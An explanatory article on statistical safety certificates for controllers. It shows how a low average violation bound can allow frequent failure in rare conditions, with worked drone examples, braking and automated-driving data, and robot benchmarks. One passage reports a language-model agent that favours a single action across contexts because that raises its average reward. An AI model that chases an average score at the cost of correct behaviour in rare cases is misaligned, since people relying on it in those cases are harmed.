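# How a low average violation bound can hide frequent failure in particular operating conditions

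## What does a bound on the violation probability promise?

A bound on the violation probability is a statistical guarantee that limits how often an automatic controller will break its safety requirement. Engineers usually obtain it by running the controller many times under randomly chosen circumstances and counting the failures. This method is attractive because it needs no mathematical model of the machine or its surroundings. But the bound applies to an average over all the circumstances in which the machine might operate, such as different weather, loads or terrain, so a controller can satisfy it and still fail very often in rare circumstances.

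### Controllers, runs and mixtures

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into actions. In a delivery drone, it reads the altimeter, camera and motion sensors many times a second and sets the speed of each rotor. Engineers can derive a controller from the equations of flight or fit one to data, for instance by training a neural network in a simulator until it lands the drone well. A controller fitted to data is called a learned controller. Nobody can tell how a network will behave in a given wind by inspecting its thousands or millions of parameters, so the evidence for its safety comes largely from trials.

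A run is one trial from start to finish. Suppose the maker of an automatic landing system for a delivery drone tests it in calm air, in gusts and in icing. Each landing is a run. A run passes if the drone comes down upright, inside the pad and below a set speed. Otherwise, it is a violation, or failure.

Some things that affect a landing, such as single eddies and sensor noise, change from moment to moment, and nobody can know them in advance. Others stay the same for the whole landing, and someone could know or measure them, such as whether the air is calm or gusty, whether ice is forming on the rotors, and how heavy the parcel is. These lasting circumstances make up the operating condition. A mixture is a probability distribution over operating conditions, which gives the share of runs that occur under each one.

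The average violation probability, V, is the probability that a run ends in a violation when the operating condition is also drawn at random from the mixture. V therefore depends on both the controller and the mixture. The same landing software has one V under a coastal depot's weather records and another under a mountain depot's. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) point out in *The scenario approach for systems and control design* that the probabilities sometimes measure how likely situations are and sometimes only the relative importance the designer attaches to them.

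Nobody can observe V directly, only a finite number of runs, so a certificate contains two numbers. The level, ε, is the certificate's upper bound on the violation probability V. The confidence parameter, β, is the chance that an unlucky sample of runs makes that bound false.

### Testing a controller that no longer changes

The simplest certificate comes from freezing the controller and testing it. The maker draws n independent landings from the mixture, with a fresh operating condition each time, and uses none of them for training. Suppose all n pass. If V were exactly ε, a clean record of that length would have probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and for any larger V the probability would be smaller still. It is enough, then, to choose n so large that (1 − ε)ⁿ is no more than β, which gives the zero-failure rule:

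n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 1% and β = 5% the right-hand side is 298.07, so the maker needs 299 clean runs. (With 298 the chance of a misleading clean record is still 5.004%.)

When some runs fail, the exact binomial bound, which statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson bound, takes over. After k failures in n runs, one looks for the failure rate v at which the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is just β:

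Σ C(n, i) vⁱ (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i runs out of n. The solution v is the upper bound on V, because if the rate were any higher, the probability of so few failures would be below β. A single failure among 299 landings raises the bound from just under 1% to about 1.58%, which is too high for the 1% certificate. A maker who wants to certify 1% even with one failure needs to plan for 473 runs, or 628 to allow two.

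The test plan has to be fixed before the data are collected. If a maker fails the test, patches the software and tests again until some version passes, β = 5% no longer holds for the process as a whole. For example, if twenty successive versions each have V slightly above 1%, each has almost a 5% chance of passing a 299-run test, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

None of this depends on what is inside the controller, so the test suits neural networks. It also needs fewer runs than cruder methods. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed checking a finished design on fresh samples with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability. At 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, their formula requires 18,445 runs. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hoeffding's inequality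 estimates V to within a margin on both sides, whatever its value, while the zero-failure rule only has to exclude values above 1%.

### Designing from scenarios

The engineer can also use random samples earlier, while choosing the design. In the scenario approach, she draws N independent instances of the uncertainty, called scenarios, and writes down the constraint that each one places on the design. Among the designs that satisfy all N constraints, she chooses the one with the lowest objective value. The theory then gives a bound on V for that design. Calafiore and Campi introduced the approach for optimization problems and then applied it to control engineering. Their 2006 paper, *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, gave an explicit bound on the number of samples needed to design a controller. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification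 of User-Specified Properties*, stress the practical benefit of using the same data for the design and the certificate, with no separate test set.

The design is chosen to satisfy all N scenarios, so they cannot count as N clean test runs, and the guarantee must be weaker than such runs would give. For convex problems, how much weaker depends on d, the number of decision variables. Roughly, a problem is convex if any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and the objective has no local minimum worse than the global one. Calafiore and Campi proved that at most d of the N scenarios affect the solution, in the sense that removing one of them would change it.

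A short argument bounds the average violation probability. Suppose we take N + 1 draws, set each aside in turn, and solve the problem with the remaining N. The solution can fail on the draw set aside only if removing that draw changes the solution to the full problem, and at most d draws have this property. Because the N + 1 draws are interchangeable, the chance of failing on a new draw, averaged over samples, is at most d/(N + 1). *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves a formal link between scenario bounds and conformal prediction, a method that puts guaranteed ranges around predictions.

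An average over samples is weaker than a certificate for the sample in hand. Calafiore and Campi closed the gap with Markov's inequality, at considerable expense: for a problem with two variables and ε = β = 1% they needed 19,999 scenarios. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the sharp result. For every convex program with d decision variables,

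P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

where the probability on the left refers to the drawing of the N scenarios. For problems in which exactly d scenarios always hold the solution in place, the two sides are equal, so nobody can improve the bound for convex problems in general. The two-variable problem now takes 662 scenarios.

The sum on the right is the lower tail of a binomial distribution, the chance that a controller with failure rate ε fails fewer than d times in N runs. With d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, which gives the zero-failure rule. Designing a controller with three variables at ε = 1% and β = 5% takes 628 scenarios, the same number needed to test a frozen controller with two failures allowed.

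Solving the tail formula for N requires a computer, so engineers often use a simpler condition that is sufficient but asks for more data:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

Campi and colleagues applied the simple condition to the design of a compensator, a device that cancels a measured disturbance, for a system with four uncertain parameters. They had to choose two gains and minimize an upper limit on the output variance, so d = 3. With ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the condition gives N = 5,206. The resulting compensator keeps the variance at or below 1.16 for all but at most 1% of the possible systems, unless the sample was unrepresentative, which has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. The simple condition is convenient but requires more scenarios than Campi and Garatti's tail formula. For d = 10, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, it requires 4,303 scenarios, while the tail formula requires 2,942.

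This theorem does not cover neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem. Also, when d exceeds N, the sum equals 1 and the bound gives no information. Later versions of the theory replace d with the smallest number of scenarios needed to reconstruct the solution, counted after the problem is solved. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, describe how this idea has been extended well beyond convex problems. For a learned controller, though, it is still simpler to freeze the controller and test it on fresh runs.

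### What each probability refers to

β concerns the luck of the sample. Campi and colleagues describe a "bad set" of possible samples, those too unrepresentative to support any conclusion; in the most extreme case every draw is the same. For the drone, a bad sample might be one in which the landings happened to fall almost entirely in calm air. β caps the chance of drawing a sample that makes the certificate false. It is cheap to reduce because it enters the formulas through a logarithm. At ε = 1%, going from β = 5% to β = 10⁻¹⁰ raises the number of clean runs from 299 to 2,292. Cutting ε by a factor of ten, with β still at 5%, costs more than that: 2,995 runs. Wooding and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ as typical choices for β.

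ε concerns the next run. By then the sample is history and V is a definite, if unknown, number. What remains random is the new landing, including its operating condition, which chance again picks from the whole mixture. The scenario literature has a name for this layering, and it appears in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012): a "double-level-of-probability approach".

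Neither number describes a particular operating condition. Reducing β to 10⁻¹⁰ makes it practically certain that the average violation probability is at most 1%, but the 1% still applies only to the average over all conditions. A dispatcher who can see ice on the rotors wants to know how often landings in icing fail, because her next landing is no longer a random draw from the whole mixture of conditions. The 299 clean runs behind the certificate may have included many icing landings, a handful or none, and the certificate would be the same in each case.

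### What "distribution-free" covers

These bounds are often described as "distribution-free". *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026), which tests a scenario-based controller on a model of a Boeing 747, explains the term as validity for any probability distribution, with no assumption that the uncertainty is Gaussian or bounded. This does not mean that the guarantee holds in all weather. It means that the engineer can use the bound without knowing the mixture of operating conditions, as long as she can draw samples from it.

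But the drone's maker does have to draw her samples from the same mixture to which the certificate will apply. Calafiore and Campi note that the same probability distribution is used both to generate the samples and to measure violations. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, give a guarantee for systems with unknown dynamics that likewise holds for any distribution of states, as long as the samples come from that distribution. So she may pick any mixture, draw landings from it, and obtain a valid bound on V for that mixture. If she draws landings from a blend of calm air, gusts and icing, the theorem gives a bound for the blend, not for icing alone.

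An example in Calafiore and Campi's founding paper shows that a design can have a low violation probability and still always fail under particular conditions. An uncertain quantity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the designer wants to make a number x as small as possible. The requirement is that x be at least a million if the uncertain quantity falls in the lowest millionth of its range, and at least zero otherwise. To meet the requirement in every case, the designer must set x to a million. If the designer accepts a violation probability ε above one in a million, x can be zero. Calafiore and Campi used the example to show how much performance can improve when a tiny probability of violation is allowed. But the design x = 0 fails every time the uncertain quantity falls in that lowest millionth, even though the bound on V holds.

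The same limitation appears when an overall bound is applied to only part of the state space. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) starts from a violation bound over all states of a system and derives a guarantee for the states inside a smaller set. This requires dividing the allowed violation probability by the probability of the smaller set, so the less probable that set is, the weaker the guarantee inside it.

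## How high can the failure rate in one condition be when the average is low?

The division that Wu, Xue and colleagues used for a smaller set of states also gives the highest failure rate possible in one kind of weather under a certificate. It uses only the definition of an average.

Suppose an engineer sorts the operating conditions into classes before she sees any test data, so that every run falls into exactly one class. Statisticians call such a class a stratum. The weight of stratum k, written p_k, is the share of the mixture that falls in it. The conditional failure rate, v_k, is the probability that a run in that stratum ends in a violation. A random run therefore falls in stratum k and fails with probability p_k v_k, and adding these products over all K strata gives the average violation probability:

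V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + p_K v_K

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed V. If the certificate is true, V is at most ε, which means that p_k v_k is at most ε too. Dividing by the weight, and remembering that a probability cannot exceed 1, gives a ceiling on the failure rate in each stratum:

v_k ≤ min(1, ε/p_k)

Under a 1% certificate, a stratum that makes up half of the mixture can fail in at most 2% of its runs. The ceiling rises to 10% for a stratum that makes up a tenth of the mixture, and to 50% for one that makes up a fiftieth. A stratum that makes up a hundredth or less can fail in every run while the certificate still holds.

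This ceiling is the lowest possible without further information, because some controllers reach it. A controller that never fails outside stratum k and fails at the rate ε/p_k inside it has an average violation probability of exactly ε, so the certificate is true. Only one stratum at a time can be at its ceiling in this way, because failures there already bring the average to ε.

Collecting more runs does not solve the problem if the engineer only counts failures. The number of failures in n independent runs follows a binomial distribution that depends on the controller only through V. Two controllers with the same V therefore have the same distribution of failure counts, even if one spreads its failures evenly and the other has them all in one stratum. The engineer cannot tell them apart using a pooled bound, which is an upper bound on V computed from all runs together.

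An engineer can still force the ceiling down by demanding a much lower average. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in a stratum of weight 1%, she has to show that V is at most 0.01%, which takes 29,956 clean runs instead of 299. (For prediction ranges, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, prove the matching lemma.)

### A landing system that fails in ice

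In this invented example, the drone lands in calm air 90% of the time, gusty air 9% and icy air 1%. Its landing software fails in 0.1% of calm landings, 0.5% of gusty ones and 60% of icy ones. The table shows what each condition adds to V, what a test of 10,000 landings would typically find, and the ceiling on each condition's failure rate under a 1% certificate.

| Condition | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution to V | Runs | Failures | Ceiling at ε = 1% |
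|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 9,000 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Gusts | 9% | 0.5% | 0.045% | 900 | 5 | 11.1% |
| Icing | 1% | 60% | 0.6% | 100 | 60 | 100% |
| All | 100% | 0.735% | 0.735% | 10,000 | 74 | – |

With 74 failures in 10,000 runs, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence is about 0.90%, so the maker can issue the 1% certificate. The certificate is true, because V is 0.735%. The software still fails in 60% of icy landings, although the statistical analysis is correct and the sample was not unlucky.

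A second landing system that fails in 0.735% of landings in every kind of weather would have the same expected number of failures and earn the same certificate. But its risk of failure when landing in ice would be less than 1% instead of 60%.

If the maker recorded the weather for each run, the log shows that 60 of the 74 failures happened in icing, which made up only 1% of the landings. Reporting only the total number of failures hides this warning.

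A shorter test may never produce the warning. In a test of 299 landings, only about three take place in ice. The software has an 11% chance of completing all 299 without a failure, which would leave no failures to sort by weather.

### Conditions missing from the sample

Some conditions are so rare that even a long test can miss them. If a condition has weight p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. If freezing rain, a part of the icing stratum, occurs in one landing in 10,000, a test of 10,000 landings has about a 37% chance of including no freezing rain. If the test includes none, the software could crash every time in freezing rain and the maker could not learn this from the log.

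Seeing the condition once may not help much. If the software fails in 60% of landings in freezing rain, a random landing has a 0.006% chance of being a freezing-rain failure, and a log of 10,000 runs has about a 55% chance of containing no such failures. The maker needs 29,956 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one landing in freezing rain.

There may also be many such conditions. If there are twenty, each with a weight of 0.01%, a test of 10,000 landings will on average include no landings in about seven of them. Together they can add at most 0.2 percentage points to V, so the certificate can still hold even if the software fails every time in all twenty.

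### Training on an average

So far the 60% has been an assumption. One reason to expect gaps of this kind in practice is that engineers often train controllers to do well on average.

In domain randomization, for example, engineers train a controller on many simulated versions of a machine by drawing new physical parameters for each episode. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the average return over all these versions. A poor return on one version counts only in proportion to how often that version comes up.

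For the drone, one percentage point of failures in calm air counts as much toward V as 90 points in icing. A software change that cut icing failures from 60% to 52% but raised calm-air failures from 0.1% to 0.2% would increase V from 0.735% to 0.745%, so an optimizer that minimizes V would reject it.

Icing accounts for 82% of the drone's V, so the optimizer would strongly favor a change that helped in ice and did no harm elsewhere. Frequent failure in ice can persist when improving icy landings makes landings in other conditions worse, or when the training data contain too few icy landings to learn from.

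*Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, analyzes a simple case of such competition, with two contexts and two actions. The agent learns to choose its action according to the context if the training tasks are balanced enough, but if one action is right too often, the agent can raise its average reward by favoring that action in both contexts. A landing controller trained mostly in dry air might similarly learn to ignore its ice sensor.

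A bound similar to ε/p_k applies in robot learning. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, study robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The usual training loss is a sum over behaviors, each weighted by its share of the data, so the loss on one behavior can be as high as the average loss divided by that behavior's share. They also show that a simple policy with a single adjustable number learns the average of the values that the behaviors require, weighted by their shares. If the demonstrations required a setting of 1 in ordinary air and 2 in ice, and 1% of them came from ice, the robot would learn 1.01.

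Parekh and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. In the balanced dataset, each position had 21 demonstrations. When they cut one position to 9 demonstrations and raised the other two to 27 each, the success rate at the position with 9 fell significantly. That position had both fewer demonstrations and a smaller share of the dataset, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

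A more lopsided dataset can produce a much wider gap. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, trained a simulated three-joint arm to push a disk to a goal. Their training log had 950 episodes with a clear path and 35 in which the arm had to push the disk around an obstacle. When the training algorithm sampled the log uniformly, the arm succeeded in 100% of the clear-path tasks and 49% of the obstacle tasks.

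If these tasks came up in practice in the same proportions as in the log, the arm's average failure rate would be only about 1.8%. Obstacle tasks would make up 3.6% of the mixture, so the ceiling on their failure rate would be about 51%. The arm's actual failure rate on them is 51%, which matches the ceiling to within rounding because practically all of its failures occur in these rare tasks.

Saxena and Scheinker raised the success rate on obstacle tasks to 69% by replaying unusual stretches of the log more often. A sampler that was given a list of the rare episodes and drew half of its training data from them reached 74%. How often the rare episodes are sampled therefore explains a good part of the gap but not all of it. The obstacle tasks are also harder, and replaying 35 episodes more often does not make those episodes more varied.

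The arm still scored 100% on the clear-path tasks when the first method rebalanced its training data, but protecting a rare group can also worsen average performance. In simulations in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), the model that minimized the average loss had the best average and the worst loss on the minority group. A model built to protect the worst-off group did well on the minority but had somewhat worse average performance.

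### Discarding inconvenient scenarios

The scenario approach, in its basic form, gives rare conditions some protection, because a single icy scenario constrains the design as much as any other. A later version of the method can remove this protection by letting the designer discard some scenarios to get a better objective value. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains that discarding removes outliers that would leave too few acceptable designs. For a landing system, those outliers might well be the landings in ice.

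Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, worked out what discarding does to the guarantee. For a convex problem with d decision variables, N scenarios and k discards,

P(V > ε) ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k + d − 1

The designer may choose the k scenarios to discard by any rule, including repeatedly removing whichever scenarios prevent a better objective value. However, the theorem assumes that the final design violates every discarded scenario.

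In their example, Campi and Garatti fitted a band around a curve so that it contained 2,000 data points. The narrowest band they found was 6.08 wide. After they greedily removed 90 points, the width fell to 2.06, while the bound on the probability that a new point lies outside the band rose from 1.7% to 9.7%. The bound depends on the number of points removed, so it would still be 9.7% if all 90 came from one short stretch of the curve.

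Suppose the drone's designer has three variables to set and draws 10,000 scenarios. At ε = 1% and β = 5%, the formula allows her to discard well over 50 of them. A condition of weight 0.5%, such as severe icing, accounts for about 50 scenarios. If she discarded them all, her design would fail in every severe-icing scenario she had drawn and still keep its 1% certificate.

*On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos, 2020) gives a tighter bound for scenarios removed in batches, again on V alone. In one of its examples, the uncertain quantity is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the designer wants the smallest x that is at least as large as every sampled value. If she draws 10,000 values and discards the 50 largest, x is about 0.995, and all failures occur in the narrow range above it.

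### The same software in different weather

Even if the drone's three failure rates stay the same, V can differ widely between depots. It would rise to 6.13% at a mountain depot where 80% of landings are calm, 10% gusty and 10% icy, and drop to 0.14% at a coastal depot where 90% are calm, 10% gusty and none icy.

The 1% certificate can become false even without a move to the mountains. If gusts stay at 9% of landings and the additional icing landings replace calm-air ones, V exceeds 1% once icing passes about 1.44% of landings, which could happen in one bad winter. A maker could also lower V by adding calm-air landings to the test mixture, without improving performance in any condition.

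### A published certificate

Anyone can calculate the ceiling for a published certificate that gives its mixture weights. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for deciding whether a trained controller may run an industrial process, and evaluates it in simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant. The test can approve the controller, reject it or abstain, in which case a conventional controller takes over.

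Jang and colleagues use a mixture of 70% nominal cases and 30% stress cases, which have disturbances such as sensor noise and delays. A controller fails a case if a score based on its violations, tail risk and recovery time falls below 0.8. They require that the probability of approving a controller and then seeing it fail be at most 10% over this mixture.

If all the failures occurred in stress cases, this probability could be as high as 10%/30%, or about 33%, in those cases. This figure includes rejected controllers, which count as harmless. If the test approved only half of the controllers, the approved ones could fail in two-thirds of their stress cases and still meet the requirement.

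The paper's theorem gives a slightly different guarantee. Under its definition, a controller is unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the cases drawn from the mixture, and the probability that a randomly chosen controller is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. A controller that fails in exactly 5% of cases therefore counts as safe, although it may fail in 16.7% of the stress cases. The theorem also does not limit how often an unsafe controller fails after approval. In the worst case, every controller is approved, 10% of them always fail, and the other 90% fail 5% of the time. The probability that a controller is approved and then fails is then 14.5%, which is more than the requirement allows.

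The guarantees permit these rates, but the simulated controllers may have done much better in stress cases. They did much better on average, with about 4.4% of the approved controllers turning out to be unsafe. But that figure rose to 19.4% when the actual mixture differed from the assumed one by 30%, and regular recalibration lowered it only to 9.2%. Jang and colleagues describe their guarantee as marginal, meaning that it holds on average, and list conditional guarantees as an open problem.

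## Do real systems show such gaps?

Researchers have measured such gaps in car brakes, robot arms and image classifiers. Crash records for automated cars also suggest them, although few records show how far the cars drove in each condition. A certificate that permits frequent failure in one condition doesn't show that any real controller fails that way. The drone's 60% figure was invented, and the simulated arm that failed half of its obstacle tasks had only 35 examples to learn from.

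A poor figure in one condition is not always a failure rate that an average has hidden. If the condition had few runs, the figure may be due to chance. The condition may also be hard for any driver or operator, in which case the gap reflects the condition more than the controller. Or the tests behind the good overall figure may not have included the condition, in which case the average could not have hidden failures there.

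### Automatic braking for pedestrians

Many cars can detect a pedestrian ahead, warn the driver and brake if the driver does not react. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) measured how well this works on public roads for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. She compared cars of the same model with and without the system, using models on which it was optional. Her data included 1,483 pedestrian crashes from police reports in 18 states. After adjustment for differences between drivers and cars, cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes per insured year (95% confidence interval 14% to 38%).

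To break this figure down by lighting, Cicchino needed to know how much each car drove in the dark, which insurance records do not show. As a stand-in, she used crashes in which the car was struck from behind, because a car's own pedestrian brakes should not affect how often other drivers run into it. If cars with the system have fewer pedestrian crashes in the dark for each time they are struck from behind in the dark than cars without it, the system is probably helping there.

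This method left 646 pedestrian crashes from states with sufficiently detailed records. The table gives the main results from the full study, which accompanies *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), a request by IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) for a rule on such brakes. An odds ratio of 0.75 means the odds of a pedestrian crash were 25% lower with the system, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

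| Condition | Share of crashes | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 59% | 0.68 | 0.51–0.91 |
| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | 30% | 0.67 | 0.44–1.01 |
| Dark without street lighting | 11% | 1.32 | 0.75–2.33 |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | 8% | 1.32 | 0.70–2.50 |
| Car turning | 30% | 1.10 | 0.71–1.68 |
| Car not turning | 70% | 0.66 | 0.51–0.87 |
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.59–0.95 |

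The overall benefit of about a quarter is thus an average of roughly a third in lit conditions and no visible benefit on unlit roads. Odds ratios do not average exactly, but weighting the ratio for each of the three light conditions by its share of crashes gives 0.75, the same as the overall result. When Cicchino excluded unlit roads, high speed limits and turning cars, the reduction in crashes per insured year rose from 27% to 49%.

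The estimate for unlit roads is uncertain because only about 70 of the crashes happened there, and its interval runs from a 25% reduction to more than a doubling. Comparing the effect in the dark with the effect in daylight is more informative. If there were no real difference between them, one this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The figure for turning is 4%, while the differences between speed limits could more easily be due to chance. Cicchino made six such comparisons, and none would survive a strict correction for testing several at once. But she chose these conditions partly because earlier track tests had shown problems in the dark and in turns.

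Darkness is hard for human drivers, and in the same study the odds that a crash involved a pedestrian were more than six times as high on unlit roads as in daylight. That difficulty does not explain why the brakes stopped helping, because Cicchino compared cars with and without the system in the same darkness. The overall figure included ordinary driving on unlit roads, so her study is a real case of an average hiding a poor result, although that result is a missing benefit and not a failure rate.

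Track tests support the same conclusion. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes running eight small SUVs through the institute's daytime test in full darkness. Performance generally fell by one grade with high beams and by two with low beams. A Volkswagen that relied on radar alone did as well in the dark as by day, but it was the worst performer by day. A Toyota with both camera and radar did best with low beams, even when the testers fitted it with poor headlights, so good performance in darkness is possible.

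The problem persists in cars newer than those in Cicchino's study. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) again found that the benefit for pedestrians and cyclists varied with the lighting. In American Automobile Association track tests reported by Streetsblog USA (2025), the newest systems failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark, at only about 25 mph.

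The brakes help least on unlit roads. IIHS and HLDI report that these roads accounted for 14% of US pedestrian crashes in 2020 but 36% of the fatal ones.

### Crash records without mileage

Evidence on more automated cars is harder to interpret. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or assisted driving with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most similar situations, vehicles with the more advanced systems were less likely to crash than human-driven ones. The exceptions were at dawn and dusk, when their estimated chance of a crash was 5.25 times that of human-driven vehicles, and during turns, when it was 1.98 times.

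The comparison with human drivers addresses the objection that dusk is hard for everyone. The conditions also come from real traffic, so they belong to the mixture. But this case-control study only matches crashes that are alike in other respects and compares how common different circumstances are in each group. Because the data include only crashes, the study cannot by itself show how often a vehicle crashes per mile at dusk, and Abdel-Aty and Ding call the number of accidents per distance traveled crucial.

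According to Courthouse News, 11% of the automated vehicles' accidents in the study happened in rain, against 5% of the human drivers'. But an automated fleet that drove 11% of its miles in rain would produce the same figure even if it were no worse in rain than in dry weather. Chance may also have affected the result for dawn and dusk, because these periods are short and only 4% of the pedestrian crashes in Cicchino's detailed sample happened then. The factor of 5.25 is a good reason to collect mileage by time of day, but it should not be read as a failure rate.

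The same gap in the data affects a federal inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD monitors the road with cameras alone. It is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs them and warn the driver in time to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility.

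By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. It then upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis, the next stage of a defect investigation (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to recognize the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA listed six further incidents for study.

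In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asked Tesla for the system's detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and for monthly mileage by driving mode. The inquiry still appears to be open, since Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, an article about a crash on October 13, 2026, describes the inquiry in the present tense.

NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common" in driving, so poor visibility is part of the mixture of operating conditions. Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility, which cannot be determined from total mileage in each driving mode. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told investigators that limits in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. Human drivers also crash in fog. The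 case therefore does not establish that FSD's failure rate is much higher in poor visibility. The late warnings are a separate problem, because a driver cannot compensate for a weakness without knowing that the car has entered the condition in which it appears.

### Robot arms with a moved camera

A benchmark avoids the problem of missing mileage because its designers decide how many trials to run in each condition. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can of soup. Learned controllers, which roboticists call policies, turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The best ones succeed in more than 95% of the standard trials.

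*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tasks with one thing changed at a time: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the arrangement of objects, the wording of the instruction or the noise in the images. One version of the OpenVLA-OFT policy succeeded in 97.6% of the standard trials. Its success rate was 91.6% with changed lighting, 57.9% with a moved camera and 30.6% with a different starting pose. The success rate of another policy, π0, fell from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose.

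The standard trials hardly vary the camera or the starting pose, so the 97.6% success rate left out these failures rather than averaging them away. An average would hide them if someone used the policy in a mixture that included these conditions. Suppose a workshop ran OpenVLA-OFT in the standard setup for 99% of its tasks and with a changed starting pose for the other 1%. The average success rate would still be 96.9%, even though about 69% of the tasks with a changed starting pose would fail.

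Fei and colleagues then built a larger benchmark, also called LIBERO-Plus, from 10,030 changed versions of the tasks. In this benchmark, every kind of change belongs to the mixture and has a known weight. Other groups have since adopted it. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual protocol, in which the policy trains only on the standard tasks and its overall score is the share of the 10,030 variants that it completes.

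The table shows success rates for four policies. The second is OpenVLA-OFT after training on more than 20,000 additional demonstrations with more varied scenes. The third is ABot-M0, which *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluates, and the fourth comes from *JevVLA* (2026).

| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variants | 16% | 15% | 11% | 11% | 100% |
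| OpenVLA-OFT | 56% | 22% | 93% | 91% | 68% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, more varied training | 93% | 30% | 95% | 94% | 80% |
| ABot-M0 | 66% | 61% | 95% | 94% | 80% |
| JevVLA | 76% | 66% | 88% | 87% | 80% |

The last three policies have nearly the same overall score, but their success rates from a changed starting pose range from 30% to 66%. For the policy with more varied training, changed starting poses make up 15% of the variants and just over half of the failures.

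Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. ABot-M0 completed 1,050 of the 1,599 variants with a moved camera, or 66%. The margin of error is about two percentage points if the variants count as independent trials. Many of them are versions of the same task, so the true margin is probably wider, but it would have to be several times wider to explain the difference between this rate and the 95% completed under changed lighting.

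It is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from the conditions themselves. Moving the camera does not make the soup can harder to grasp, and the second policy's 93% shows that a robot can handle the change. None of the four policies exceeds 66% with changed starting poses, and some of those poses might be hard for any controller. *RoboSeed* warns that the categories differ in difficulty and composition, so the comparison does not establish what causes the gaps.

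The 80% is also not a low failure rate in the sense of a safety certificate, and the benchmark's designers chose the weights used to calculate it. But the benchmark does show that an overall score can be a poor guide to performance in a condition that makes up a sixth of the trials.

A policy can have the best overall score and still fail often in particular conditions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its policy succeeds in 87.8% of all variants, the highest total among the policies it compares, but in only 58.4% of those with rearranged objects and 60.9% of those with a moved camera. The best competitor scores almost 15 points higher with a moved camera. Extra training can also help much more in some conditions than in others. In the experiment by Fei and colleagues, the more varied demonstrations raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 37 points with a moved camera but by only 9 from a changed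 starting pose.

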